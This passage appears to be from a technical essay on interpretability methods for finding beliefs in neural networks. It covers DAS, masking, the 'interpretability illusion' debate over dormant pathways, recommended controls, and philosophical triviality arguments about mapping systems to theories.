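Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the task with two pairs of objects, which they call hierarchical equality. Each object was a list of random numbers. They trained a network with three hidden layers until it judged pairs of unfamiliar objects perfectly, then froze its weights. The high-level model was the circuit that works out whether each pair matches (S₁ and S₂) and then compares the results.

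They looked for S₁ and S₂ in blocks of adjacent neurons and in the assignment of neurons closest to the rotation that DAS had learned. In the first layer, the best block had an IIA of 60% and the closest assignment had 73%. In a layer of 16 neurons, DAS reached 88% with one dimension for each variable, 97% with two, and 100% with eight.

The search among neurons was far from complete. Geiger and colleagues estimate that there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 of 32 neurons, and trying them all at the speed of their search would take roughly 19 years. DAS took about eight minutes. The DAS scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs, so they show that a good rotation exists for those pairs but not how well it would work on new ones.

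Two further checks on the same network are relevant to beliefs. The first tested a different high-level model, which also solves the task but stores the first object itself and leaves all the comparing until the end. Its match to the network scored about 50%, no better than chance. The second used another rotation to search within the S₁ subspace for a smaller part that carried the first object. This also scored about 50%, so the subspace seems to carry the relation between the objects rather than the objects themselves.

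The second check gave a different result in BERT, an early language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that scored 100% as the variable for whether the first word implies the second. But part of that subspace scored up to 98% as the identity of a single word. The subspace actually held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. A subspace that passes the test for a belief could likewise hold two separate records, one of what the agent saw and one of what it heard.

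### Learning the number of dimensions

With DAS, the experimenter has to guess k or repeat the search for many values. Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Interpretability at Scale*, learns it along with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight M_i between 0 and 1, the share of that coordinate that comes from the source run:

z* = Qᵀ [ M ∘ Q z_s + (1 − M) ∘ Q z_b ]

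The symbol ∘ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. For a single variable, the weights are essentially M_i = sigmoid((c − i)/β), where the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Gradient descent adjusts the boundary c, and the temperature β controls how blurred that boundary is. If c is 2.5 and β is 1, the first four weights are 0.82, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.18. If β is 0.1, they are almost exactly 1, 1, 0 and 0. The experimenter lowers β during training, so the search starts with a soft boundary and ends with a definite number of dimensions. For the final test, the experimenter sets every weight to 0 or 1. With several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates with a boundary at either end.

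Wu and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told it to say yes only if a price lay between two given amounts. They compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| High-level model | Best IIA |
|---|---|
| Checks the price against the lower limit first | 90% |
| Checks both limits separately, then combines the results | 86% |
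| Compares the price with the midpoint of the range | 70% |
| Stores the whole range as one variable | 72% |

Random rotations scored about 50% for the first two and 60% for the others, so the gap between good and bad hypotheses is wider than it looks from the raw scores. In successful runs, each variable needed only 5–10% of the 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400.

Muratore and Mathis mention two other variants. MDAS also trains the subspace so that intervening on it leaves other attributes unchanged, and HyperDAS uses a second network to choose where to intervene.

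### Choosing from a fixed list

Desiderata-based masking is a more restricted search. The experimenter starts with a fixed list of candidates, such as neurons, attention heads or directions, and learns a switch for each one that determines whether to copy it from the source run. The method builds on earlier work such as *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, in which De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) learned masks that selected small sets of neurons.

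*Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023) added "desiderata", which are sets of examples. Each example has an original input, an alternate input and the answer the network should give after the swap. During training, a candidate's value is w·v + (1 − w)·v_alt, where v is its value in the original run, v_alt is its value in the alternate run and w is between 0 and 1. A penalty keeps down the number of candidates whose values are copied from the alternate run, and the researchers round every w to 0 or 1 at the end.

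Davies and colleagues trained a mask to select the components of LLaMA-13B, a language model, that fetch the value of x in simple arithmetic problems. Copying those components from a problem with a different x should change the answer. Copying them from a problem that differs only in having a minus sign instead of a plus should change nothing. When the mask was trained on the first requirement alone, it met that requirement 93% of the time but the second only 11%. It had mostly selected components in late layers, which may simply write out the finished answer. When trained on both requirements, it selected ten of 1,640 components and met the first requirement 84% of the time and the second 82%. In a search for the belief, the stories in which only the desires differ serve the same purpose as the problems in which only the sign differs.

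Masks can also choose among directions. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) applies a mask to the singular vectors of a model's activations, which are the main directions in which the activations vary. Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with several kinds of mask. On the school science questions, they searched Gemma-2 for the position of the correct option. At the best layer, DAS scored 88%. Masks scored 81% over the main directions of variation, 80% over neurons, and 70% over the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a state down into many features. But DAS scored only 35% on the digit to carry when Gemma-2 adds two numbers, while a mask over neurons scored 43%. Non-linear maps have since raised scores on the benchmark, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, but they also make the alignment more flexible.

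DAS is the natural choice for finding a candidate, but a mask has far less freedom to fit the training pairs by accident. At a site with 4,096 neurons, a mask has 4,096 on/off settings, while a full rotation matrix in DAS has 16.8 million entries.

### The experimenter's choices and their controls

| Choice | What can go wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Layer and position | The best of many sites wins by luck, or carries the finished answer | Choose the site on some stories and score it on others; change the answer words; include a site that comes too early to carry the variable |
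| Number of dimensions | Too few miss part of the variable; too many bring in other information | Report several sizes; search inside the subspace; repeat the search on an untrained network |
| Objective | The search produces whatever answers it is trained to produce | Train again with shuffled or arbitrary labels |
| Training pairs | The subspace depends on the wording or on one kind of story | Include pairs where nothing should change; test on new objects and wordings |
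| Random starting point | The search gets stuck on a poor rotation | Use several starting points and report all the results |

Running the search on untrained networks shows how much it can achieve by chance. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that performed the pairs task at chance level. DAS couldn't raise IIA above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Wu and colleagues got an IIA of up to 69% from an untrained network the size of Alpaca, when always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. That alignment scored 0% on their tests with new wordings and inputs.

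The alignments in the real Alpaca passed those tests. One alignment, trained on a single price range, scored 94% on that range and 95% on a different one. A second alignment still scored 83% when the researchers put irrelevant text before the instruction, and 83% when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". With the new answer words, the scores dropped mainly in the last few layers at the final position, where the state had probably begun to encode the answer itself.

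The training objective can also inflate an effect, and shuffled labels control for this. In *CausalGym*, a set of grammar tests, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) trained DAS to make a model produce "dog" and "give" where "he" and "she" belonged. They then subtracted the score on this control task from the ordinary score. Before the subtraction, DAS scored 9.95 in their largest model and the directions found by probes scored 3.42, on a scale that measures how far an intervention shifts the odds between two answers. After the subtraction, DAS scored 2.48 and the probes scored 3.79.

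### How researchers use it in 2026

Recent studies often look for a single direction when a variable has only two values. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) does this at each candidate layer and position, then checks which inputs can exchange states successfully. Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, train a control with flipped labels for every intervention and use five random starting points.

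Boguraev and Mahowald's tests on new sentences are a good model for testing a folk theory. "I saw what she got" is a complete sentence, but "I saw that she got" needs an object. They trained DAS on simple sentences like these, then tested the direction it found on more complicated ones, such as "I saw what she went back and got". The more strongly a model treated "what" as the missing object in a complicated sentence, the better that direction worked. This suggests that the models use the same mechanism for both kinds of sentence, which testing only on simple sentences couldn't have shown.

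*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses Boundless DAS to compare three explanations of how a model chooses a pronoun. A story might refer to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", after which the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. It could retrieve the pronoun bound to the technician, repeat the most recent pronoun, or follow a stereotype about technicians. The researchers searched every second layer of six models for a subspace corresponding to each mechanism. They found some support for all three explanations in every model, with best scores between 60% and 100%.

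They then froze each rotation and tested it on stories designed to isolate the other mechanisms. In Qwen2.5-7B, the recency rotation scored 90% on one set of stories, while the other two scored 32% and 39%. Across models, however, the rotations for binding and for stereotypes tended to succeed and fail together, so the separate searches for these two variables may have found largely the same subspace.

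Trinley and colleagues also ran an analysis that patched whole states, with no learned rotation. They combined the three mechanisms into one formula that predicts the probability of each pronoun. Its predictions closely matched the models' behavior, with similarity scores from 0.915 to 0.995. In OLMo-2-7B, the binding subspace had scored 94% in the search, but leaving binding out of the formula didn't worsen the fit. Intervening on a subspace can therefore be very effective at changing a model's answer even when the mechanism it stands for adds nothing to predictions of the model's ordinary behavior.

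### Setting up the search for the key and the box

The search for belief and desire should use one rotation with two blocks of coordinates, with k_B coordinates for the belief and k_D for the desire. Because the blocks are at right angles, swapping one leaves the coordinates of the other unchanged. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) similarly gives each of several variables its own subspace. Each attitude has two values here, so one dimension for each is a sensible start.

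1. Pick a site in the part of the story that comes before the two endings diverge, and repeat the search at several layers.
2. Draw a base story and one or two source stories. Swap the belief, the desire, or both from different sources.
3. Run the altered network with each ending, and work out the predicted box A* and answer R* from the folk model.
4. Adjust Q to reduce the combined loss, − Σ [ log p(A*) + log p(R*) ].
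5. Freeze Q, and score it on stories with new objects, names, containers and phrasings.

The training stories need the same variety as in the earlier test, and the test stories should also use different answer words, such as the colors of the boxes instead of "left" and "right".

Two more demanding tests leave out part of the folk theory during training. In one, the experimenter trains the belief subspace only on the choice of box, then checks whether the same swap also changes what the agent says about the key. If it does, that effect can't have come from training for it. In the other, the experimenter trains only on agents who see the key and tests on agents who hear about it. A failure there is less informative, because a record of what the agent saw fits the training stories as well as a belief does, and the search may have found that record instead. The experimenter should then train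 on both kinds of story before rejecting the site.

The frozen belief subspace should also fail the test for desire. If it carries only the belief, it will pass just 4 of the 16 pairs, those in which the base and source agents have the same attitudes. A much higher score would mean that the effects of the two subspaces overlap, as seemed to happen in the pronoun study.

Finally, the experimenter should search inside the belief subspace for a record of what the agent heard. Suppose the source agent sees the key on the left, hears that it is on the right, and believes what it saw. The base agent sees nothing and hears that the key is on the left. Swapping the whole subspace should leave the base agent's answer at "left". If swapping a smaller part of it changes the answer to "right", that part carries a report the source agent didn't believe, and the supposed belief is at least partly a collection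 of evidence.

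## When the intervention creates the effect it reports

Even if the search finds a direction that changes both the box the agent opens and its answer about the key, in new stories as well as old ones, that direction may do nothing when the network runs normally. Replacing part of a state can produce a combination of values that no story produces, and the later layers may respond to that combination as if the belief had changed.

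### A network small enough to check by hand

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a simple example of a network with one input, x, and three hidden units, which hold (x, 0, x). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x. To apply this to the key and the box, let x be 1 if the key is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and let the output be the agent's answer.

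Now run the network on x = 1 and copy the state from a run on x = −1 along the direction a = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The formula for swapping a single direction gives:

- z_s − z_b = (−2, 0, −2)
- a · (z_s − z_b) = −√2
- z* = (1, 0, 1) − √2 a = (0, −1, 1)
- output = 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1

The agent now answers "left", as if the swap had changed its belief. But the direction doesn't include the third unit, which is the only one that carries x to the output. Copying whole units gives a different picture:

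| Copied from the run on −1 | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The direction combines two units. The first is causally disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but no value it could take would affect the output. The second is dormant. It could affect the output, but it is 0 on every input. The difference between the two runs along the combined direction comes entirely from the first unit. The swap moves the state along that direction by that difference, which changes the second unit too. Makelov and colleagues prove that the effect is largest when the two units have equal weight. Half of the difference in the disconnected unit then ends up in the dormant one, as it does here.

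### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and the text ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", so the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to find the other name and copy it.

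The MLP of layer 8, the small network that transforms each position's vector separately, is between these two groups of heads. The earlier research had found that it contributes little to the task, but Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on its hidden neurons and found a direction that seemed to carry the order of the names. They tested it on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording.

The measure was the logit difference, the logarithm of the odds the model gives "Mary" over "John". It averaged about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1. A fall of 100% would make the odds even, and a larger fall would mean the model favored the wrong name.

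| What they copied | Fall in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

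Copying the direction in the MLP cut the logit difference nearly in half, while copying the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part of it that the later layers can't read. The direction in the residual stream hardly depended on such a part. (Every direction in the residual stream affects some later head, so for this row they counted as disconnected whatever the three main name-copying heads don't read.)

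Giving DAS more dimensions didn't help. Intervening on a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP cut the logit difference by 62%, but by only 17% once the researchers separated the disconnected parts from the rest. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, trained a new direction on that random MLP, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The effect was stronger than before, so the direction's success depended more on the MLP's position in the network than on anything the MLP had learned.

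Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output. Information in the residual stream can usually be detected in those dimensions, whether or not the MLP uses it. Some combination of hidden neurons can also produce almost any signal that later layers use. If one layer computes the key's location and a much later layer uses the result, an experimenter could therefore appear to find the belief in every MLP between them.

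### Changing a fact where the model doesn't store it

In the conference version of the same paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) ran a second set of experiments on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, which completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". They trained one direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, covering eight relations. Swapping along these directions often changed the answer, while copying the whole MLP or using only the connected part of the direction had almost no effect. The difference between the two subjects' states had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the disconnected part of the direction and only about 0.4 with the connected part (1 would be a perfect match).

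This explains a puzzle about editing facts. A rank-one edit changes a model's answer permanently by adding a very simple matrix, abᵀ, to the output weights W of one MLP. Hase and colleagues had found that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. For any swap along a direction v from a source state u_s into a base state u_b, there is an edit with the same effect at that position:

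a = [v · (u_s − u_b)] W v, with any b for which b · u_b = 1

If the swap works through a dormant pathway, so does the edit. Makelov and colleagues also did the reverse, using interventions on one direction to approximate edits made by a standard method. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part, the intervention scored less than 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model assigns all probability to the new answer.

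An editing method is meant to change the model, so it can use a dormant pathway. But a successful edit doesn't show that the model stored the fact where the edit was made. Likewise, if editing a layer makes a network act on a new belief, it doesn't follow that the old belief was in that layer.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the mathematics but object to the word "illusion". They argue first that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. Everyone agrees that the third unit in the toy network really carries x. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). If x is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, swapping along the whole direction gives an output of 5. Swapping along the connected part gives 1.8, only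 20% of the effect.

That figure depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. A footnote in the reply suggests that rescaling it to length 1 would strengthen the objection, but in this network rescaling restores the full output of 5. The test still isn't much use here, because the "illusory" direction also gives 5 after rescaling. With only one output, every direction that affects it has the same connected part, apart from its length. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where removing the disconnected part still leaves 768 dimensions.

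Their second argument is about geometry. The states that inputs can produce usually occupy only part of the space of possible states. In the toy network they lie on the line through (1, 0, 1), so any movement along this line also changes the disconnected first unit. There is no reason to expect a network's normal variation to avoid the directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that faithfully describes this variation will often have a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues call this "a simple fact about the geometry of representations".

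Third, they point out that the toy network has more than one correct description. If we rotate the first two units by 45 degrees, we can describe the network as computing x − x + x. It copies the input to the output twice, and a third term cancels one of the copies. On this description, the supposedly illusory direction is one of the two copies. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in the toy network. But they argue that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, even though different components seem to do different jobs.

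Finally, Wu and colleagues criticize the experiments:

- The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of the answers, in a model that gets about 91.6% of them right. They read this as a failure to find any structure.
- The logit measure can make a trivial change look large. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same.
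- The directions for facts each came from a single pair. Such a direction matches a dummy model that always returns the source's answer, and it probably wouldn't work on other facts.
- A difference in how strongly two parts of a direction vary with the input is only a correlation, and can't support a causal claim.

The objection about facts is a good one, because the conference version says that the effect seems strongest when a method overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both that version and the reply. The objection about the 4.2% is weaker. Four heads write the signal about the order of the names, so one component could be important without being able to switch the answer alone. The test on new sentences also makes overfitting an unlikely explanation for the 46.7%.

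Wu and colleagues also repeated the search and got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. So both sides would look for the variable in the residual stream. They still disagree about how to describe an effect that one part of a component produces and the rest of it cancels. Makelov and colleagues admit that the MLP could contain two real signals that cancel. They think this is unlikely because strong signals rarely cancel almost exactly, and because almost every MLP between a sender and a receiver would have to contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues say that well-supported cases would be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". The result with random weights favors Makelov and colleagues, at least if the question is what the MLP learned in training.

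### Whose effect is it?

The argument so far concerns a few directions in two old models. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask more generally when part of a state has a larger effect than the whole. They use whole-state patching as the reference because it involves no learning and transfers only what the network computed at that site.

Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each coordinate. To first order, meaning as long as the output responds roughly in proportion to the change, swapping along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

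e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

The separate effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to w · Δ, the effect of copying the whole state. One direction's effect can therefore exceed that total only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number.

The rule holds exactly in the toy network because the network is linear. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output from 1 to −1, an effect of −2. Swapping along (1, −1, 0)/√2 gives the state (0, 1, 1) and raises the output from 1 to 3, an effect of +2. The two effects add up to 0, which is also the effect of copying the first two units in full.

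A larger effect doesn't mean a direction isolates the variable better. Suppose the input changes only the first of two coordinates, so Δ = (1, 0), and the output depends equally on both, so w = (1, 1). Swapping the first coordinate has an effect of 1, the same as copying the whole state. The direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, because it also moves the second coordinate, which the input never changed. If w is (0, 1) instead, copying the whole state has no effect, but the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5 because it combines a disconnected direction (the first coordinate) with a dormant one (the second).

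A method that rewards larger effects will tend to choose such halfway directions. DAS usually rewards larger effects because its cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, even beyond that answer's probability in the source run.

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this problem in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks. They started with the readout, the last state before the output. Everything that affects the answer passes through it, so copying the whole state from another input has exactly the same effect, T, as switching to that input. Intervening on a single direction trained with cross-entropy had an effect larger than T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model.

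They then changed only the objective, starting from the same initial directions. With a squared error that penalized any departure from T, the median distance from T was 3.0%. They also tried CDAS, a variant proposed in 2026 by Bao and colleagues, who thought that maximizing a probability encourages overfitting. CDAS trains the swap to reproduce the source run's probabilities for all possible next words, and its median effect was between 0.91 and 1.06 times T. The size of the effect at the readout therefore depends largely on the objective the experimenter chose.

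If all pairs of inputs share one readout direction, the largest effect a single direction can have is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times T, where θ is the angle between w and the average change in the state. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, which gives a limit of about 3.3 T. An experimenter can calculate this limit before training anything.

Testing on new examples doesn't solve the problem. On separate test prompts about facts such as a city's language, DAS still exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where any direction could do so. It also exceeded T in all 84 cases in a set of grammar tasks where Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only whether the subject was singular or plural, so a second feature that changes along with the variable doesn't explain the excess either.

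### Sites where the network does nothing

Inside the network, the effect of whole-state patching differs from site to site and has to be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in the six smallest models at 18,221 sites, each a combination of layer and sentence region. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of these sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, whether they copied the site alone or together with another region of the same layer. Most of the DAS effects at these 4,300 sites were small, with a median of 0.04 T, but one in ten was above 0.43 T.

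Much of the excess came from attention. A word's influence depends on how strongly later positions attend to it, and patching along a learned direction can raise this attention where copying the whole state would leave it unchanged. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention at its values from the base run, 58% of the summed excess disappeared, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

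Here are some of their results from having Qwen2.5-0.5B sum up the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". The numbers are multiples of T.

| Site | Whole state | DAS | DAS with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
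| The readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |

"Cherished" at layer 10 looks like a better place to find the sentiment than "sweet" at layer 8 when judged by DAS alone, but a worse one when judged by whole-state patching.

Inside the network, changing the objective helps only if the new target is local to each site. Whole-state patching had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites. A squared-error objective with T, the effect of the whole input, as its target still produced effects at 4,354 of them, and CDAS produced effects at 3,720. When the target was each site's own whole-state effect, the squared-error objective stayed close to that effect. The difference of means, which is the direction from the average state for one value of the variable to the average state for the other, also stayed close to it on tasks where the variable determines the answer.

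A larger effect can't raise IIA if whole-state patching already gives the right answer for every pair. But at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites where DAS had the larger effect, it also had significantly higher accuracy than whole-state patching, with a median of 33% against 16%. An experimenter could mistake that difference for a better alignment.

Tanyel and Ayvaz also found an error in the code released with the *CausalGym* grammar tests. The code swaps the word positions of the base and source inputs, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. Correcting the error raises the probes to about the level of whole-state patching, and DAS remains above that level.

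Comparison with whole-state patching tests the size of an effect, so it can miss a bad direction. In the toy network, patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output exactly as much as copying the whole hidden layer. The comparison reveals the problem only if the experimenter also copies the first two units alone. Conversely, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted as faithful cut the logit difference by 140.7%, against 123.6% for whole-state patching. A direction whose effect somewhat exceeds that of whole-state patching may therefore still be roughly right.

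### States that no input produces

Another check is to compare the altered state with the network's normal states. Grant and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), showed that many common interventions produce states outside the normal range. They call this divergence harmless if it doesn't matter to the claim under test, for example because it has no effect on later layers, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or triggers otherwise dormant behavior.

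Distance from the normal states doesn't distinguish the two kinds of swap. The toy network's normal states all have the form (x, 0, x). Copying the third unit, which uses the real pathway, gives (1, 0, −1), which is 1.41 away from the nearest normal state. Swapping along the misleading direction gives (0, −1, 1), which is closer, at 1.22.

Grant and colleagues reduce both kinds of divergence by adding a training penalty for departures from normal values along the directions that matter causally. They tested this only in a few simple settings and have no general method for identifying the pernicious kind. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains that such a method is hard to develop because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so there are no known cases to check it against.

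### Why an occupant has to act in ordinary runs

In the toy network, the first unit has the causes of a belief about the key but none of its effects. The second unit can produce those effects, but the input never changes it, so neither unit occupies the role. The experimenter connects them for one run by swapping along the combined direction. On Lewis's account, the occupant is the state that *typically* plays the role, but this connection doesn't exist in any ordinary run.

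A functionalist might reply that roles include counterfactual effects. Someone who wants the key would open the other box if they came to believe the key was there. A belief about what to do in a fire may never cause anything, because there may never be a fire. Causal abstraction also defines implementation by the results of interventions, most of which have no equivalent in ordinary use. So it may seem arbitrary to dismiss an effect because it appears only under intervention.

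But the counterfactual in the role is about what would happen if the agent's state were as it is when the agent has the other belief. We can test this for the first two units of the toy network by copying both from the run on x = −1, and the answer doesn't change. The misleading swap sets the second unit to −1, a value it doesn't have on any input, so its result is about a different counterfactual, which isn't part of the folk-psychological role.

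An unusual state can still be legitimate. A successful belief swap always creates an agent whose belief doesn't fit what it saw and heard, because the intervention is meant to separate a state from its usual causes. Copying the third unit also separates its value from its usual causes, but the new value is one that the unit regularly has, and it affects the output through the same weight as in any other run.

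A dormant pathway could still be part of a belief's role, because a pathway is dormant only relative to a set of inputs. The network's beliefs about fires would also look dormant in stories without fires, but an ordinary story about a fire would activate them. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether inputs can open the hidden routes that their interventions opened. Anyone who claims that such a route is part of a belief's role should be able to produce a story that opens it and show that the route then responds to what the agent sees and hears as the folk theory requires.

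### The checks in order

Whole-state patching copies the desire along with the belief, so the experimenter needs a third, matched story to get a reference for the belief alone, one in which the agent has the source agent's belief and the base agent's desire. Copying the whole state from this story changes the belief but not the desire.

1. Choose sites in the residual stream if possible. At a given position, every later layer receives its information from that position through this stream, so earlier information can't bypass the site the way it can bypass an MLP.
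2. Before training anything, copy the whole state from the matched story into the base story. Record how far the log odds move for the box and for the answer. Also copy the site together with one other region of the same layer, and subtract the effect of copying that region alone. Use the larger of the two results as the reference, and choose the extra region on the training stories.
3. Train the belief direction and measure its effect on new stories, in log odds as well as IIA. Divide it by the reference, with a margin of error.
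4. If the reference is about zero and the learned effect isn't, don't count the effect as evidence that the network uses the site.
5. If the learned effect is larger than the reference, don't treat the excess as evidence for the site. Train the direction again with a squared error aimed at the reference, or use the difference of means between stories with the two beliefs, and see whether the folk model's predictions still hold.
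6. If the site is inside an MLP, remove the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, rescale the rest to length 1, and repeat the swap. Also copy whole any small group of neurons that contains the direction. A real carrier should keep most of its effect both times.
7. Repeat the swap with later attention frozen, and do the same with whole-state patching. Losing the effect isn't decisive alone, because a real mechanism can work through attention, as the one that finds "Mary" does. It is suspicious if only the learned direction loses its effect.
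8. Compare the altered states with those from ordinary stories in which the agent has the same belief and desire. If some coordinate that affects the output has a value that none of those stories produces, look for an ordinary story that does produce it. If there isn't one, leave that coordinate out of the swap and measure the effect again.

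## Which mappings from network to folk theory should count

A belief direction that passes all these checks still depends on the experimenter's decision, made before the search began, to allow no mapping more complicated than a rotation. This restriction matters because without limits on how a system may be mapped to a theory, almost any system passes the test for almost any theory. Philosophers knew about this problem long before anyone ran the test on a neural network.

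### Rocks, walls and buckets

Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that a rock runs every simple program, and John Searle wondered whether his office wall was running WordStar, an early word processor. Putnam's proof relies on the principle, discussed in Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), that an ordinary physical system is in a different total state at every moment. Suppose that over four minutes an agent believes a key is on the left, then on the right, then on the left, then on the right. In the same four minutes, a rock passes through four different total states, r₁ to r₄. If we define "left" as "r₁ or r₃" and "right" as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through the agent's beliefs in the same order. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* describes the resulting objection that attributing a computation to a physical system has no significant empirical content.

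The mathematician Max Newman made a parallel objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell's view that we can learn from science only about the structure of the physical world. Suppose someone says that, among three objects a, b and c, there is a relation that holds from a to b, from b to c, and in no other case. Three objects form nine ordered pairs, and in logic any set of those pairs counts as a relation. That gives 2⁹ = 512 relations, and one of them has the required pattern whatever the objects are like. So we learn from the claim only that there are three objects.

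Ramsey sentences face the same objection. *Three Arguments For Humility* explains that a Ramsey sentence keeps all of its theory's consequences in old terms, so the same observations confirm both the sentence and the theory. If its variables can stand for any sets, the Ramsey sentence adds little to those consequences beyond a claim about how many things exist.

Lewis's folk theory is partly protected against arbitrary mappings because "causes" is one of its old terms, and writing down a list of pairs does not make one state cause another. But this protection is incomplete if any grouping of physical conditions, such as "r₁ or r₃", can count as a state.

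Putnam's rock is fairly easy to dismiss because the labels cover only what actually happened, not what the rock would have "believed" if someone had moved the key. Chalmers's account excludes it by requiring the right causal relations among separate parts. But in 2009 the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gave a version of the argument that also covers unrealized possibilities, and used it against functionalism. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* describes Godfrey-Smith's example.

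A vending machine takes 5-cent and 10-cent coins and sells Coke for 15 cents, so it needs three internal states: empty, 5 cents in, and 10 cents in. Suppose someone drops the coins into a bucket of water instead. Each coin leaves the water in a new state and makes a unique pattern of ripples. A designer who knew enough about the water could sort the possible ripples into three lists, then build a device that does nothing, hands over a Coke, or hands over a Coke and 5 cents in change, depending on the list. Until the lists run out, the bucket responds correctly to any series of coins. We can also group the states of the water under "empty", "5 cents" and "10 cents" so that every transition comes out right.

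Godfrey-Smith calls the part of a system that connects it to its surroundings, such as the retina in humans, the transducer layer. He argues that any sufficiently complex system would behave exactly like an intelligent agent if it had the right transducer layer. The threat to functionalism, he writes in *Online Papers*, is that a functional description of a mind either applies trivially to any complex system or describes only behavior.

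Schiller replies by restricting which physical states may share a label. Two states count as the same computational state only if someone could swap them without changing the system's behavior or having to adjust the transducer layer. Two similar logic gates in a computer meet this condition, but two states of the water don't, because swapping them changes the ripples that follow, and the designer's lists no longer fit.

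This is close to an interchange intervention between two runs in which a variable has the same value. But a designer who expected the swaps could have added the new ripples to the lists in advance, and then the bucket would pass. The proof of the corresponding theorem about neural networks uses much the same trick.

### A theorem about neural networks

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) doesn't allow a new transducer layer. The inputs keep their ordinary meaning, and the output is the network's most probable answer. The experimenter can vary only the mapping of internal states. At each layer, they may re-describe the state with any invertible map, copy some of the new coordinates from a source run, and translate the result back. DAS is the special case in which the map is a rotation.

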